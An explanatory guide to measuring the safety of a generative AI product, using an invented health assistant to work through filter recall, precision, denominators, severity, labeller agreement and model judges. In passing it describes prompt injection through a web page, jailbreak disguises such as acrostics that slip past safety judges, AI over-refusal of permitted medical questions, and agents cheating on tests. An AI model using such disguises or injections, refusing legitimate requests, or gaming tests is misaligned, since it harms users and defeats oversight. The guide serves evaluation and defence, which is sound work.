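# Layered safety metrics for a generative AI product: input, model behaviour, output, user impact and operations

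## The five layers of a generative AI product and the basic measures

A generative AI product, such as a chatbot, uses a machine-learning model to produce text, images, sound or video in response to a person's request. It can cause harm by giving instructions for a crime, stating a falsehood as fact or revealing someone's private data. Even sound advice can cause harm if the reader misunderstands it and acts on the misunderstanding. Safety metrics are the numbers a product's team uses to track how often these things happen and how well its safeguards work.

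A product contains more than its model, so a team can measure it at several layers. Five layers cover most of what a team can observe: what the product receives (input), how the model responds to it (model behaviour), what the product returns (output), what happens to the people who read it (user impact), and how well the organisation notices and stops failures (operations). This division is a working convention, not a standard, and Microsoft, Google and a US government agency each divide the subject differently.

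Every calculation uses the same invented product, a public health-information assistant. This chatbot answers questions about symptoms, medicines and local services. It handles 1,000,000 conversations a week, and 2,000 of them contain a request that its policy forbids, such as one for a method of self-harm or a way to get prescription drugs without a prescription. All figures about the assistant are made up for illustration.

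### One message through the assistant

A parent writes that a four-year-old has had a fever for two days, gives the child's weight, and asks how much paracetamol is safe. An input filter checks the message before the model receives it. A filter, which many papers call a guardrail, is a classifier outside the main model that blocks or flags text. This message is harmless and should pass. One metric for this layer is the filter's recall, the share of forbidden requests that it catches. If an update left the filter unable to recognise forbidden requests in Spanish, the model would still refuse most of them, and the answers that reach users would look almost as safe as before. The failure would be visible only in the filter's recall on Spanish messages.

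The message then goes to the model, along with a page the assistant has fetched from a medicines database, and the model answers or refuses. An example metric for this layer is the over-refusal rate, the share of allowed requests that the model refuses. If the model refused every question about children's doses, the count of harmful answers would fall, but parents would go without help.

Suppose the model answers the parent's question, which was allowed and which the model was right to answer. An output filter checks the draft for forbidden content and leaked personal data, but it is not designed to catch a wrong number of millilitres. To find that error, someone has to compare the dosage statement with its source. A useful metric at this layer is therefore the hallucination rate, in this case the share of dosage statements that the database page does not support.

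Next the parent reads the answer and acts. The team might use a follow-up survey to measure the share of users who took a suitable step. This would reveal cases where a correct answer led to a bad decision, for instance because the parent never mentioned that the child had already had a cold remedy containing paracetamol. A randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK suggests that this worry is realistic. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people work out what is wrong with them and what to do about it. The models performed well on medical benchmarks, yet the researchers concluded that people were better off with online searches or their own judgment. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the researchers also read 30 of the cases and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect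 information and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers. The three models in the trial, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are old by now and newer ones may do better. Still, existing benchmarks and simulated conversations had failed to predict the problem.

Finally, the product logs the conversation. Reviewers sample the logs, and users can report an answer. An example metric is the time between the first report of a fault and its correction, which appears only in the operations record. If the parent reports a wrong dose on Monday and nobody opens the queue until Friday, the product can keep giving the same wrong dose all week, even though the month's hallucination rate looks acceptable.

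Real safeguards follow a similar path, with some complications. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a usage policy, work on the model's training, tests before release, classifiers that run during conversations, and action against accounts. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can add instructions to the model's system prompt (the standing instructions for a conversation), which makes it harder to separate the filter from the model's own behaviour. Anthropic also summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries, because some misuse, such as an automated influence operation, may look like a violation only in aggregate.

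### Recall, false-positive rate, precision and prevalence

Four measures recur at nearly every layer, and all four are calculated from one table that compares what a detector flagged with what was actually present. The counts below are invented and describe one week of the health assistant's input filter.

| | Forbidden request | Allowed request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flags it | 1,800 | 9,980 | 11,780 |
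| Filter lets it pass | 200 | 988,020 | 988,220 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

- **Prevalence** is the share of all conversations in which the harm occurs: 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.2%. It is a fact about the traffic, whatever the filter does.
- **Recall** is the share of truly harmful cases that the detector catches: 1,800 / 2,000 = 90%.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that the detector wrongly flags: 9,980 / 998,000 = 1%.
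- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful: 1,800 / 11,780 = 15.3%.

The last figure surprises people. A filter that catches nine forbidden requests in ten and disturbs only one harmless conversation in a hundred is nevertheless wrong about five times out of six when it raises a flag. The reason is that allowed conversations outnumber forbidden ones by 499 to 1, so that one per cent of the large group comes to far more than ninety per cent of the small one. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and prevalence *p*, the relation is

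precision = *r p* / (*r p* + *f* (1 − *p*)).

On a test set with 1,000 forbidden and 1,000 allowed requests, the same filter flags 900 of the forbidden requests and 10 of the allowed ones, for a precision of 98.9%. Precision depends on prevalence, so a precision figure means little without the prevalence, and a figure from a balanced test set is almost no guide to precision on live traffic. The 9,980 false alarms are probably not spread evenly. A parent who asks what dose of paracetamol is dangerous uses much the same words as a person at risk, and has a good reason to want the answer.

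Filling in the table's second row requires knowing which of the 988,220 unflagged conversations contained a forbidden request. This is known here only because the week is invented. A real team would have to label a sample, and the 200 misses amount to about one conversation in 4,900. Raters may also disagree about the labels. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality*, and one of the two difficulties they report is getting raters to agree on safety concepts. Five interviews cannot show how common this difficulty is, but it affects every cell of a table like this one.

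### What a single score hides

The simplest single score is accuracy, the share of conversations that the filter sorts correctly. In the invented week it is (1,800 + 988,020) / 1,000,000, or 98.98%. Switching the filter off would raise accuracy to 99.8%, because with nothing flagged, all 998,000 allowed conversations would be sorted correctly.

An average over the layers fails in a different way. Imagine that the team averages five percentages: the input filter's recall, the share of allowed requests that the model answers, the share of dosage statements with support in the source, the share of users who take a suitable step, and the share of reported faults that staff correct within a day. One week the (invented) values are 90, 95, 92, 88 and 95, and the average is 92. The next week they are 70, 99, 98, 95 and 98. The average is again 92, but the input filter now misses 600 forbidden requests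 where it used to miss 200. Someone who sees only the average has no reason to look at the filter, and would not know to look there even if the average had dropped. (How the failures of several layers combine into one rate is a separate calculation, for which an average is no substitute.)

Published benchmarks still tend to use a single score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity. To show what gets lost, the paper took the share of test prompts that Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, did not refuse for each type of request, and multiplied it by the prevalence of such requests in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm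 and 84.8% of those for sexual content, which looks like a moderate difference. But requests for sexual content were over a hundred times as common. By the paper's formula, the model would let through about 11 self-harm requests and about 9,000 requests for sexual content in every million queries. (The second figure is recalculated from the paper's inputs, because the values it prints for sexual content and for violence do not follow from its formula.) The method assumes that the model refuses real requests about as often as test prompts, which may well be false, so the results are better read as orders of magnitude than as forecasts.

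A score may also describe the wrong system, because many benchmarks test a model through its API, the interface that programmers use, while the public uses it through an application. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compared modes of access and found that both the mode and the availability of web search affect what a model produces. The audit argues that an organisation that tests one mode and reports one accuracy figure cannot know whether its users get equally accurate answers or whether the safety mechanisms apply consistently. For the health assistant, a test of the model alone skips the filters and the medicines database.

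### The DeepMind scheme of 2023

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, set out an early framework for evaluating generative AI in three layers. The *capability* layer covers what the system and its technical parts do when tested in isolation. The *human interaction* layer covers what happens to the people who use the system, and the *systemic impact* layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

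The reasoning comes from safety engineering. Older methods, developed for hazardous materials and tightly constrained processes, examined how each component might fail and treated the sum of those assessments as an assessment of the whole. Weidinger and colleagues argue that this fails where people and software interact freely, because the interaction itself determines whether a risk turns into harm. They give the example of misinformation. A capability test can show that a system tends to produce false statements, but whether anyone is deceived depends on who uses the system and on features of the application, such as whether it clearly marks synthetic content. Whether public knowledge suffers depends partly on institutions that check facts.

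They then collected existing evaluations, of which 85.6% concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023, *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*). The count includes only methods that the group knew of by 10 October 2023 and that had been applied to a generative system, so it doesn't show what companies measured privately. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically, covering more than 200 evaluations published up to December 2023, and also found that few assessed anything beyond the model.

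Those percentages are three years old, and later studies have counted related things but haven't repeated the same count. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) classified papers from five AI companies and six US universities up to March 2025. It found that 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university ones dealt with high-stakes deployment issues such as medical use, persuasion or hallucination. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models. It describes their reporting on social impact as sparse, and as declining for bias and environmental impact. It left out effects on people and society after deployment, so it can't be used to check DeepMind's figures for the outer two layers.

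DeepMind's capability layer covers input, model behaviour and output, including filters. Its human interaction layer corresponds closely to user impact. One product team cannot measure most systemic effects, and the scheme has no counterpart to operations. Weidinger and Isaac call their layers "a matter of degree", and they consider application developers and public authorities well placed to assess how an application works for its different users. The team behind the health assistant would be such a developer, so it would be responsible for the human interaction layer, which has few ready-made methods.

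### The NIST categories and the state of practice

A second scheme sorts the monitoring of AI systems after release into six categories, some of which fit the five layers better than others. It comes from *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4.

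| NIST category | What it measures | Nearest layer | Where the fit fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Model behaviour, output | Changes in the incoming traffic also belong here |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Operations, in part | Covers speed and downtime, not the response to incidents |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | User impact | Includes the quality of outputs |
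| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Input | Includes deceptive behaviour by the model itself |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | None | Touches every layer |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects on people | None | Extends well past the product's own users |

"Operational" is the term most likely to cause confusion. NIST uses it for servers and service levels, whereas the operations layer is mainly about how quickly staff detect and stop a failure. NIST has no category for that because Rao and colleagues treat incident monitoring as a method that cuts across all six categories. Tests before launch fall outside the scheme. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, and the mapping above is also a matter of judgment.

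Company guidance offers other schemes. Microsoft's training page *Mitigate potential harms* divides a product into the model, the safety system, the "metaprompt and grounding" (the standing instructions and reference material given to the model) and the user experience. These layers show where to put safeguards more than where to measure. Google distinguishes four types of safety evaluation during a model's development. A team can use any of these schemes if it keeps to one and records what each number covers.

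NIST's main finding is that the field lacks settled methods. Practitioners told the agency that they had no trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring, and one said that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Others did not know what their organisation would do if a monitor detected an anomaly. Part of the difficulty is that different products need different metrics. For example, the share of dosage statements supported by a database is important for a health assistant but irrelevant to a coding tool. One participant complained that this variety prevents teams from building shared monitoring tools.

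The agency based the finding on three online workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. One workshop brought together 33 federal experts, another 26 experts from universities, industry and civil society, and the third 157 members of a NIST consortium. These figures add up to 216, but the document elsewhere gives the total as over 250. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks and extracts from the papers by theme. Staff did not record the workshops, so the quotations are near-verbatim and come from notes. This is good evidence that knowledgeable people across the field share the complaint, but it doesn't show how many teams lack agreed methods. The participants and papers were not a random sample, since the two smaller workshops were by invitation and the literature search started from papers that the agency's own experts had suggested.

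In the sorting, remarks about human factors made up a larger share of the workshop material than of the literature, which is relevant to the old DeepMind count. Rao and colleagues suggest this could mean the subject is relatively underexplored. About 84 of the 157 people at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers, so the difference is not simply between people who run AI systems and people who study them.

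## Turning a list of harms into written metrics

A team usually starts with a worry, such as "the assistant might give dangerous medical advice", and needs to turn it into a number that two people would count in the same way. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) divide this process into four levels: a broad concept, an explicit definition of it, an instrument that detects it, and the measurements themselves. They write that AI researchers and practitioners appear to jump from the broad concept straight to the instrument. The health assistant's team would do this if it asked a model to score answers for "dangerous advice" before deciding whether it is dangerous to tell a person who has talked of suicide the correct dose of a drug.

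The team works in a fixed order: it lists the plausible harms, writes a policy with examples, grades each harm by severity, chooses the layer where it can observe the harm, and then writes the metric.

### Harms and policy

The list should cover more than misuse. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) distinguishes users who ask for something harmful, such as instructions for hurting themselves, from users whose harmless request, such as a question about the right dose of a drug, carries a high risk of unintended harm. Most people come to a health assistant for ordinary help, so a list of misuse alone would probably miss much of the risk. Refusals belong on the list too, because someone with chest pain who gets no answer may wait at home.

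The policy then states what the product may and may not produce. Google advises developers to fit the policy to the product's use, make it very detailed, and give exceptions with examples. Wording borrowed from another policy can penalise acceptable answers. For example, one of Google's illustrative policies forbids content that enables access to harmful goods, and lists pharmaceuticals among them. A labeller who applied this policy to the health assistant could mark down an answer telling a patient which pharmacy is open on Sunday.

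OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a format for such policies. OpenAI and ROOST, which makes open-source safety tools, wrote the guide for a model that labels text according to whatever policy it receives. The format has four parts: an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria for what violates the policy and what does not, and short examples close to the boundary on both sides. The guide warns against words like "generally" and "usually", and recommends a route to human review for ambiguous cases. One rule in the health assistant's policy might forbid any method or quantity that would help a person harm themselves, with these invented examples:

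- **Forbidden:** a user who has mentioned wanting to die asks how much of a medicine is fatal, and the assistant gives a figure.
- **Allowed:** a parent asks for the maximum daily dose for a child, and the assistant gives it with a warning not to exceed it.
- **Allowed:** a parent has found a toddler with an empty packet, and the assistant says that the amount may be dangerous and gives the emergency number.
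- **Send to a clinician:** a user who claims to be a nurse asks for the toxic threshold, and the assistant gives it.

In guidance connected with its wellbeing research grants, Anthropic recommends involving clinical experts, particularly in cases on the border between pass and fail, like the last one.

OpenAI's sample policy on spam gives each item two labels, one for what the content depicts and one for what the user requests. The health assistant's reviewers could likewise label the request and the answer separately. A request for a fatal dose followed by a proper refusal would then count as a forbidden request without a harmful answer. The team needs both labels to calculate what share of forbidden requests get harmful answers.

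### Severity and the layer of observation

A severity scale needs few levels, provided that reviewers can tell them apart. The health assistant's invented scale has four:

- **Level 4:** the answer could kill or permanently injure someone.
- **Level 3:** it could cause an injury or illness that needs treatment, or expose someone's medical records.
- **Level 2:** it could delay care or cost the user money, without lasting effects.
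- **Level 1:** it confuses or offends, but is unlikely to affect anyone's care.

Severity is separate from a classifier's confidence. Google's *Safety and content filters* distinguishes a severity score from a probability score, which gives the likelihood that a response belongs to a category of harm. A filter may assign a probability of almost 100% to a mild insult and only 50% to a suicide method, but the second case is more urgent. How to handle doubt also depends on the harm. Under OpenAI's spam policy, labellers should lower the severity by one level when a case is unclear and seek clarification. That is sensible for advertising, but for a possible suicide method the health team would keep the higher level until a clinician had reviewed the case.

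The next step is to choose the layer where the harm leaves evidence that a person can label. A wrong dose is visible in the output, but a parent's misreading of a correct dose is not.

| Harm | Severity | Layer | First draft of the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted instruction on a web page makes the assistant promote a useless remedy | 2 | Input | Share of test pages with planted instructions that the filter catches |
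| The assistant refuses to say whether chest pain needs an ambulance | 4 | Model behaviour | Share of emergency questions that the model refuses |
| The assistant gives a method of self-harm | 4 | Output | Share of forbidden requests that end in a harmful answer |
| A user reads correct advice and still waits too long | 3 | User impact | Share of surveyed users with urgent symptoms who sought care in time |
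| A known fault stays in service | That of the fault | Operations | Time from first report to correction |

### The fields of a specification

The drafts in the table are still not specific enough. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, argue that a valid measurement must define the context and the metric as well as the concept. Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, apply this idea in a working tool at Microsoft that runs an audit from a written specification. This ties the resulting rate to a definition of the behaviour, a unit of analysis, a population, a target quantity, and the means of producing and scoring conversations. A product team also needs fields for severity, an owner and a decision, because someone has to act on the number. Here is a completed specification for the health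 assistant, with invented entries.

| Field | What the team must settle | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Event counted | What happens, in words a reviewer can apply | An answer reaches the user and contains a method, dose or source that the policy forbids |
| Denominator | The cases in which the event could have happened | Conversations with a forbidden request, including those that the input filter stops |
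| Unit | Message, conversation, user or claim | Conversation; several harmful answers in one conversation count once |
| Population | Whose conversations, and when | All public conversations in one calendar week, in every language, without staff tests |
| Labelling method | Who decides, and by which rubric | Two reviewers label a sample using version 3 of the rubric; a clinician settles disagreements |
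| Severity | Which levels count | Levels 3 and 4, with a separate figure for each |
| Owner | One person responsible for the number | The head of clinical safety |
| Decision | What may change because of it | Whether to keep the current version or return to the previous one |

A change of labelling method can move the result more than a change of product does. Fogliato and colleagues had a simulated user hold 120 six-turn conversations with GPT-5.5, then had different models judge whether each conversation was free of deception. On the same transcripts, the pass rate was 82% with GPT-5.5 as the judge, 80% with Opus 4.7 and 95% with Grok 4.3. Telling the GPT-5.5 judge to flag only unambiguous evidence raised its pass rate above 90%. The choice of judge also changed which system ranked higher. The GPT-5.5 judge put GPT-5.5 ahead of Opus 4.7 by 82% to 64%, while the Opus judge put Opus ahead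 by 97% to 80%. The study tested one behaviour with simulated users, so the size of these shifts may not carry over to health advice, but they are reason enough for the team to start a new data series whenever it changes the judge or the rubric.

### Choosing the denominator

Suppose that in one week 70 conversations end in a harmful answer, all of them after a forbidden request. The same 70 give very different percentages. (The average of five answers per conversation is invented, and the third row assumes that the input filter blocks everything it flags.)

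| Denominator | Number | Rate | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000,000 | 0.007% | How often the product gives a harmful answer |
| Forbidden requests | 2,000 | 3.5% | How often the safeguards fail when someone makes such a request |
| Forbidden requests that pass the input filter | 200 | 35% | How often the remaining safeguards fail after the first has failed |
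| All answers | 5,000,000 | 0.0014% | How rare harmful answers are among everything the assistant writes |

All four rates are correct. The specification above uses the second because the metric helps decide whether the current version's safeguards are good enough. A company that wanted to reassure the public would be tempted to publish the fourth, and a critic would choose the third.

The two rates can also change differently over time. If forbidden requests double to 4,000 and harmful answers double to 140, the rate per conversation doubles to 0.014%, while the rate per forbidden request stays at 3.5%. The safeguards work as well as before, but twice as many people receive a harmful answer. If instead an advertising campaign brings in a million harmless conversations, the rate per conversation halves although the product has not improved. A team therefore needs both rates. The leak rate,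 which was 70 per million conversations before either change, is the rate per conversation on a more readable scale.

Excluding conversations changes a rate's denominator, which can go unnoticed. In the Microsoft pipeline, a transcript is left out of the rate if none of the scoring criteria applies to it. Such omissions were rare in that study. But if the health assistant's reviewers could not classify the answers to 200 of the 2,000 forbidden requests and excluded those conversations, the rate would rise from 3.5% to 3.9%. The specification should include a rule for handling unclear cases.

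### Google's violation rate and blank response rate

In an undated developer guide that still refers to its old PaLM models, Google defines two complementary metrics. The *violation rate* counts outputs that break the content policy on a balanced adversarial dataset, which is a set of prompts designed to provoke bad output and spread across the relevant harms and uses. The *blank response rate* counts the times the product returns nothing to a prompt it is meant to answer because a safeguard blocked the input or the output. Google defines both as counts, so a team has to divide by the number of prompts to get a rate. The guide also says that teams usually measure violations by "interrater reliability", but that term normally means agreement between labellers, which indicates how far to trust a count of violations and cannot replace it.

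A team can easily improve either metric at the other's expense, for example by returning nothing, which brings the violation rate to zero, or by removing every filter, which leaves few blanks. Suppose the health team tests 500 prompts of each type and finds 25 violations (5%) and 15 blanks (3%). After it tightens the output filter, it finds 10 violations (2%) and 60 blanks (12%). If the team tracked only the violation rate, it would see a clear success and miss the increase in blanks.

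On live traffic the trade-off could be much worse than the percentages suggest. Three percentage points of 2,000 forbidden requests is 60 fewer harmful answers a week, while nine points of 998,000 allowed requests is about 90,000 more left unanswered. Both figures are probably too high, since the test prompts are more provocative or more sensitive than ordinary messages, but allowed requests still far outnumber forbidden ones. The team should also count polite refusals such as "I can't help with that", which a count of blank responses would miss.

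Google has teams define their metrics first, then set launch targets in a separate analysis of how the product fails, how often users are likely to encounter each failure and how much harm it does. That order makes it harder to change a definition so that the product meets its target.

### The Artificial Analysis taxonomy

Google's method starts with one product, whereas Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, starts with harms that matter to many companies and uses them to compare models. The benchmarking firm released a Safety Index and an Enterprise Model Risk Taxonomy, which it developed with Nvidia and Microsoft and with support from other organisations. The taxonomy has five risk areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human–AI interaction and bias.

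The first version of the index covers only a small part of this. Its listed examples are offensive cyber operations, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Artificial Analysis postpones data protection, human–AI interaction and bias entirely. Within the other two areas, it postpones malicious tool calls (harmful actions through connected software), attempts to extract a model's safety policy, and non-consensual sexual imagery. The firm says it began with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out areas where the right response is a matter of judgment, such as bias and manipulation, or depends heavily on context, such as privacy.

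That is a reasonable way to get many companies to accept one index, but the index covers few of the health assistant's risks beyond self-harm. Leaked medical records, agreement with a patient's mistaken self-diagnosis, and poorer answers for some groups of patients all fall in the postponed areas. A wrong dose is not among the examples, although Artificial Analysis notes that they are not exhaustive. The index also combines refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones into a single score, whereas Google reports two rates, and it tests open-weight models without safety classifiers. It can help the team choose a model, but the team still has to write its own metrics for the finished product.

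### Common mistakes

Labellers often disagree because the policy is too vague, but a team should check the cause before rewriting it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes. Labellers may misunderstand the task or make mistakes, which calls for training and quality control. The policy's wording may be ambiguous and need clarifying. Or labellers may hold different values, which calls for deliberation about whose view should count. Suppose two reviewers disagree about an answer on fasting during pregnancy. One may have missed a sentence, the policy may forbid "risky diets" without defining them, or the reviewers may differ on how far the assistant should respect a religious practice. A majority vote would settle the label in each case but hide the reason for the disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues add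 that ambiguity and differences in values are often hard to separate, because any clearer wording favours somebody's view.

Similar totals can hide disagreement between judges. The GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 judges in the Microsoft study differed by only two points overall, yet they gave different labels to 26 of the 120 transcripts. Opus flagged more mild concessions under user pressure, while GPT-5.5 flagged more literal factual lapses.

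Another mistake is to report a count without a denominator. "The filter flagged 11,780 conversations this week" might reflect frequent attacks, heavy traffic or an overly sensitive filter. Percentages also need a description of what they measure. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, describes one result as the chance that an attack succeeds within one attempt and another as the share of runs in which an AI agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. Without those descriptions, a reader might compare the two percentages directly. The raw count still matters for the most serious harms, because a single level 4 answer deserves investigation regardless of traffic.

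Averages can hide both severe cases and small groups. If 2 of the 70 harmful answers one week are at level 4, and 12 of the next week's 60 are, the total has fallen but the number of the most severe answers has risen sixfold. Or suppose that 1,900 of the 2,000 forbidden requests are in English and 100 are in Spanish, with 50 harmful answers in English and 20 in Spanish. The overall rate is 3.5%, but it is 2.6% in English and 20% in Spanish. An average across different types of test has the same weakness as an average across layers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models and found that three factors explained most of the differences between models: strictness of refusal, truthfulness and contextual harm.

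Finally, some metrics sit on a dashboard for months without affecting any decision. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, proposes two questions for reading any scientific result: what was measured, and what claims does it support? A product team can also ask what it would do differently if the number doubled. If nobody can say, the team should drop the metric or find a decision it can inform. The metric must also be precise enough for the decision. When Fogliato and colleagues repeated test conversations without changing the specification, the pass rate varied between 82% and 87%, so chance alone would often trigger a rule that blocked a release over a two-point drop.

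## Labelling conversations and estimating rare events

Under the health assistant's specification, two reviewers label a sample of conversations and a clinician settles their disagreements. People can't read a million conversations a week, so the team will have to estimate rates from samples and use a model judge for most of the labelling. The judge will make mistakes, and a sample small enough for people to read may contain no harmful conversations, and both problems get worse as the harm gets rarer.

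### Building the labelled set

The work starts with reading conversations, which Husain (2026) recommends doing before choosing what to measure. In *Claude's new auto eval tool*, Husain describes trying Anthropic's evaluation plugin on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. The plugin proposed several possible failures and prompted the testers to pick one before they had read any conversations, so they could not tell whether the failure occurred. For the health assistant, a few hundred random conversations might show that many users ask on behalf of an elderly parent, a case the policy's writers had not considered.

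In its November 2026 guidance on safety evaluations, Anthropic reduces the labeller's rubric to one question: given this input, did the model do the right thing? The answer depends on whether the response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be, not on what the model is capable of. A reviewer therefore has to judge the response together with the request. Anthropic also warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests that people designed.

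In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks evaluators to cite the evidence behind their definition of a pass or a fail and to note any gaps in that evidence.

Ordinary reviewers can learn to recognise most clear cases, such as an answer that names a fatal quantity or leaves out the emergency number, but only a clinician can say whether a dose is right for a child with kidney disease. Clinicians' time is expensive, so the team sends them every possible level 4 case and every disagreement. It should also send a random share of the cases on which reviewers agree, because two people without medical training can easily make the same mistake.

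Reviewers should label conversations without seeing each other's answers or the model judge's verdict, which could sway them. They also need the whole conversation and the database page the assistant used. Husain also complained that the plugin asked people to validate judgments without enough context.

### Measuring agreement

When harms are rare, the share of conversations to which two reviewers give the same label is an almost useless measure of their agreement. Suppose two reviewers label the same 1,000 conversations and each marks 20 as harmful, but only 10 of those are the same conversations. They agree on those 10 and on the 970 that both call harmless, so their agreement is 98%, even though each reviewer labels as harmless half of the conversations that the other marks as harmful.

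Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two labellers, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If both reviewers marked 2% of conversations at random, they would agree on 0.02² + 0.98² = 96.08% of them. Kappa is then (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa depends on how common the harm is, so the team should report the plain counts next to it. Here a manager would learn more from "10 in common out of 20 each" than from either percentage. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, handles more than two labellers and missing labels.

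When reviewers disagree, the team should keep both original labels and the final one, with a note on the reason. If reviewers still disagree after discussion, it is better to label the case "disputed" and apply the specification's rule for unclear cases than to force it into one class.

### How seven model judges compare

Anthropic's engineers describe an evaluation as an input to an AI system plus grading logic applied to the output. When the grading logic is a model, the team has to test it like any other detector, by comparing its labels with trusted ones. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for seven automated safety judges in Chinese.

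Researchers divided an internal safety policy into 269 specific risks and wrote a question and a statement for each, making 538 base queries. They then disguised these in 21 ways, including role-play, encoding and acrostics (texts in which the first characters of the lines spell out a message), to make another 8,877. Four models, Qwen3.5, Kimi-K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax-M2.5, answered every query, giving 37,660 answers in total. Depending on the model, 0.9% to 3.4% of answers to the base queries were unsafe, compared with 12% to 30% of answers to the disguised ones.

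Models and experts both contributed to the reference labels. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro first labelled each answer as safe, unsafe or disputed. If all three agreed, their label was kept, and experts checked a random 20% of these cases. If two agreed against one, Opus 4.8 also reviewed the case, and experts checked 40%. If all three differed, Opus 4.8 again reviewed the case, and experts checked 80%. The three experts worked blind before comparing their labels, and their decision replaced the models' label in every case they checked.

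This method directs human effort to cases where the models disagree, and a product team could copy it. However, four fifths of the unanimous labels had no human check, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss systematic errors that all three models share.

The table shows the results for the disguised queries, 20.1% of which received an unsafe answer according to the reference labels. The last column, calculated from the published rates, gives the share of answers that each judge would flag as unsafe.

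| Judge | Recall | False-positive rate | Unsafe rate by its own count |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, doubtful cases counted as unsafe | 60.2% | 14.9% | 24.0% |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, doubtful cases counted as safe | 45.4% | 6.8% | 14.6% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 15.2% |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 9.7% |
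| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 7.1% |

Seven judges scoring essentially the same answers would therefore give unsafe rates from 7% to 64%. YuFeng-XGuard comes close to the reference figure of 20.1%, but partly by luck, because it misses more than a third of the unsafe answers and its false alarms happen to roughly offset those misses. On a set where 1% of answers were unsafe, the same error rates would produce an estimate of about 13%.

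The averages also hide failures on particular kinds of query. When a query asked for an acrostic, no judge caught more than 14% of the unsafe answers, and one caught less than 1%. PolyGuard flagged at least 98% of the *safe* answers to three kinds of role-play query, so its high recall there came from flagging nearly everything. The researchers could not convert 625 of NeMo Guard's outputs into labels and left them out of its score.

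Some of the apparent errors are errors only under certain policies. In one case, a user asked the model to translate a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and dismisses talk of its dangers. The model translated it faithfully. The reference label is "unsafe" because the answer repeats the harmful message without a warning, so YuFeng-XGuard's "safe" label counts as an error. A health service might well decide that patients are entitled to an accurate translation, and under that policy YuFeng-XGuard would be right.

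The study covers single questions in Chinese under one policy and has no set of ordinary harmless requests. Its false-positive rates therefore describe safe answers to risky questions, and they probably overstate how often these judges would flag an ordinary question, such as one about hay fever. The health team can use the method but needs its own figures. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting at least the following for any judge: recall, false-positive rate and precision, how disputed cases were handled, the share of outputs that yielded a usable label, and error rates by category and type of disguise. They also advise against using the same models to create the reference labels and to validate them.

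### Correcting for an imperfect judge

The team can correct the judge's count if it knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity. *Sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of harmful conversations that the judge flags. *Specificity* is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves unflagged, or one minus the false-positive rate.

Write θ for the true share of harmful conversations. The judge's flags come partly from harmful conversations that it catches and partly from harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

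observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Gathering the terms that contain θ gives

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

and solving for θ gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

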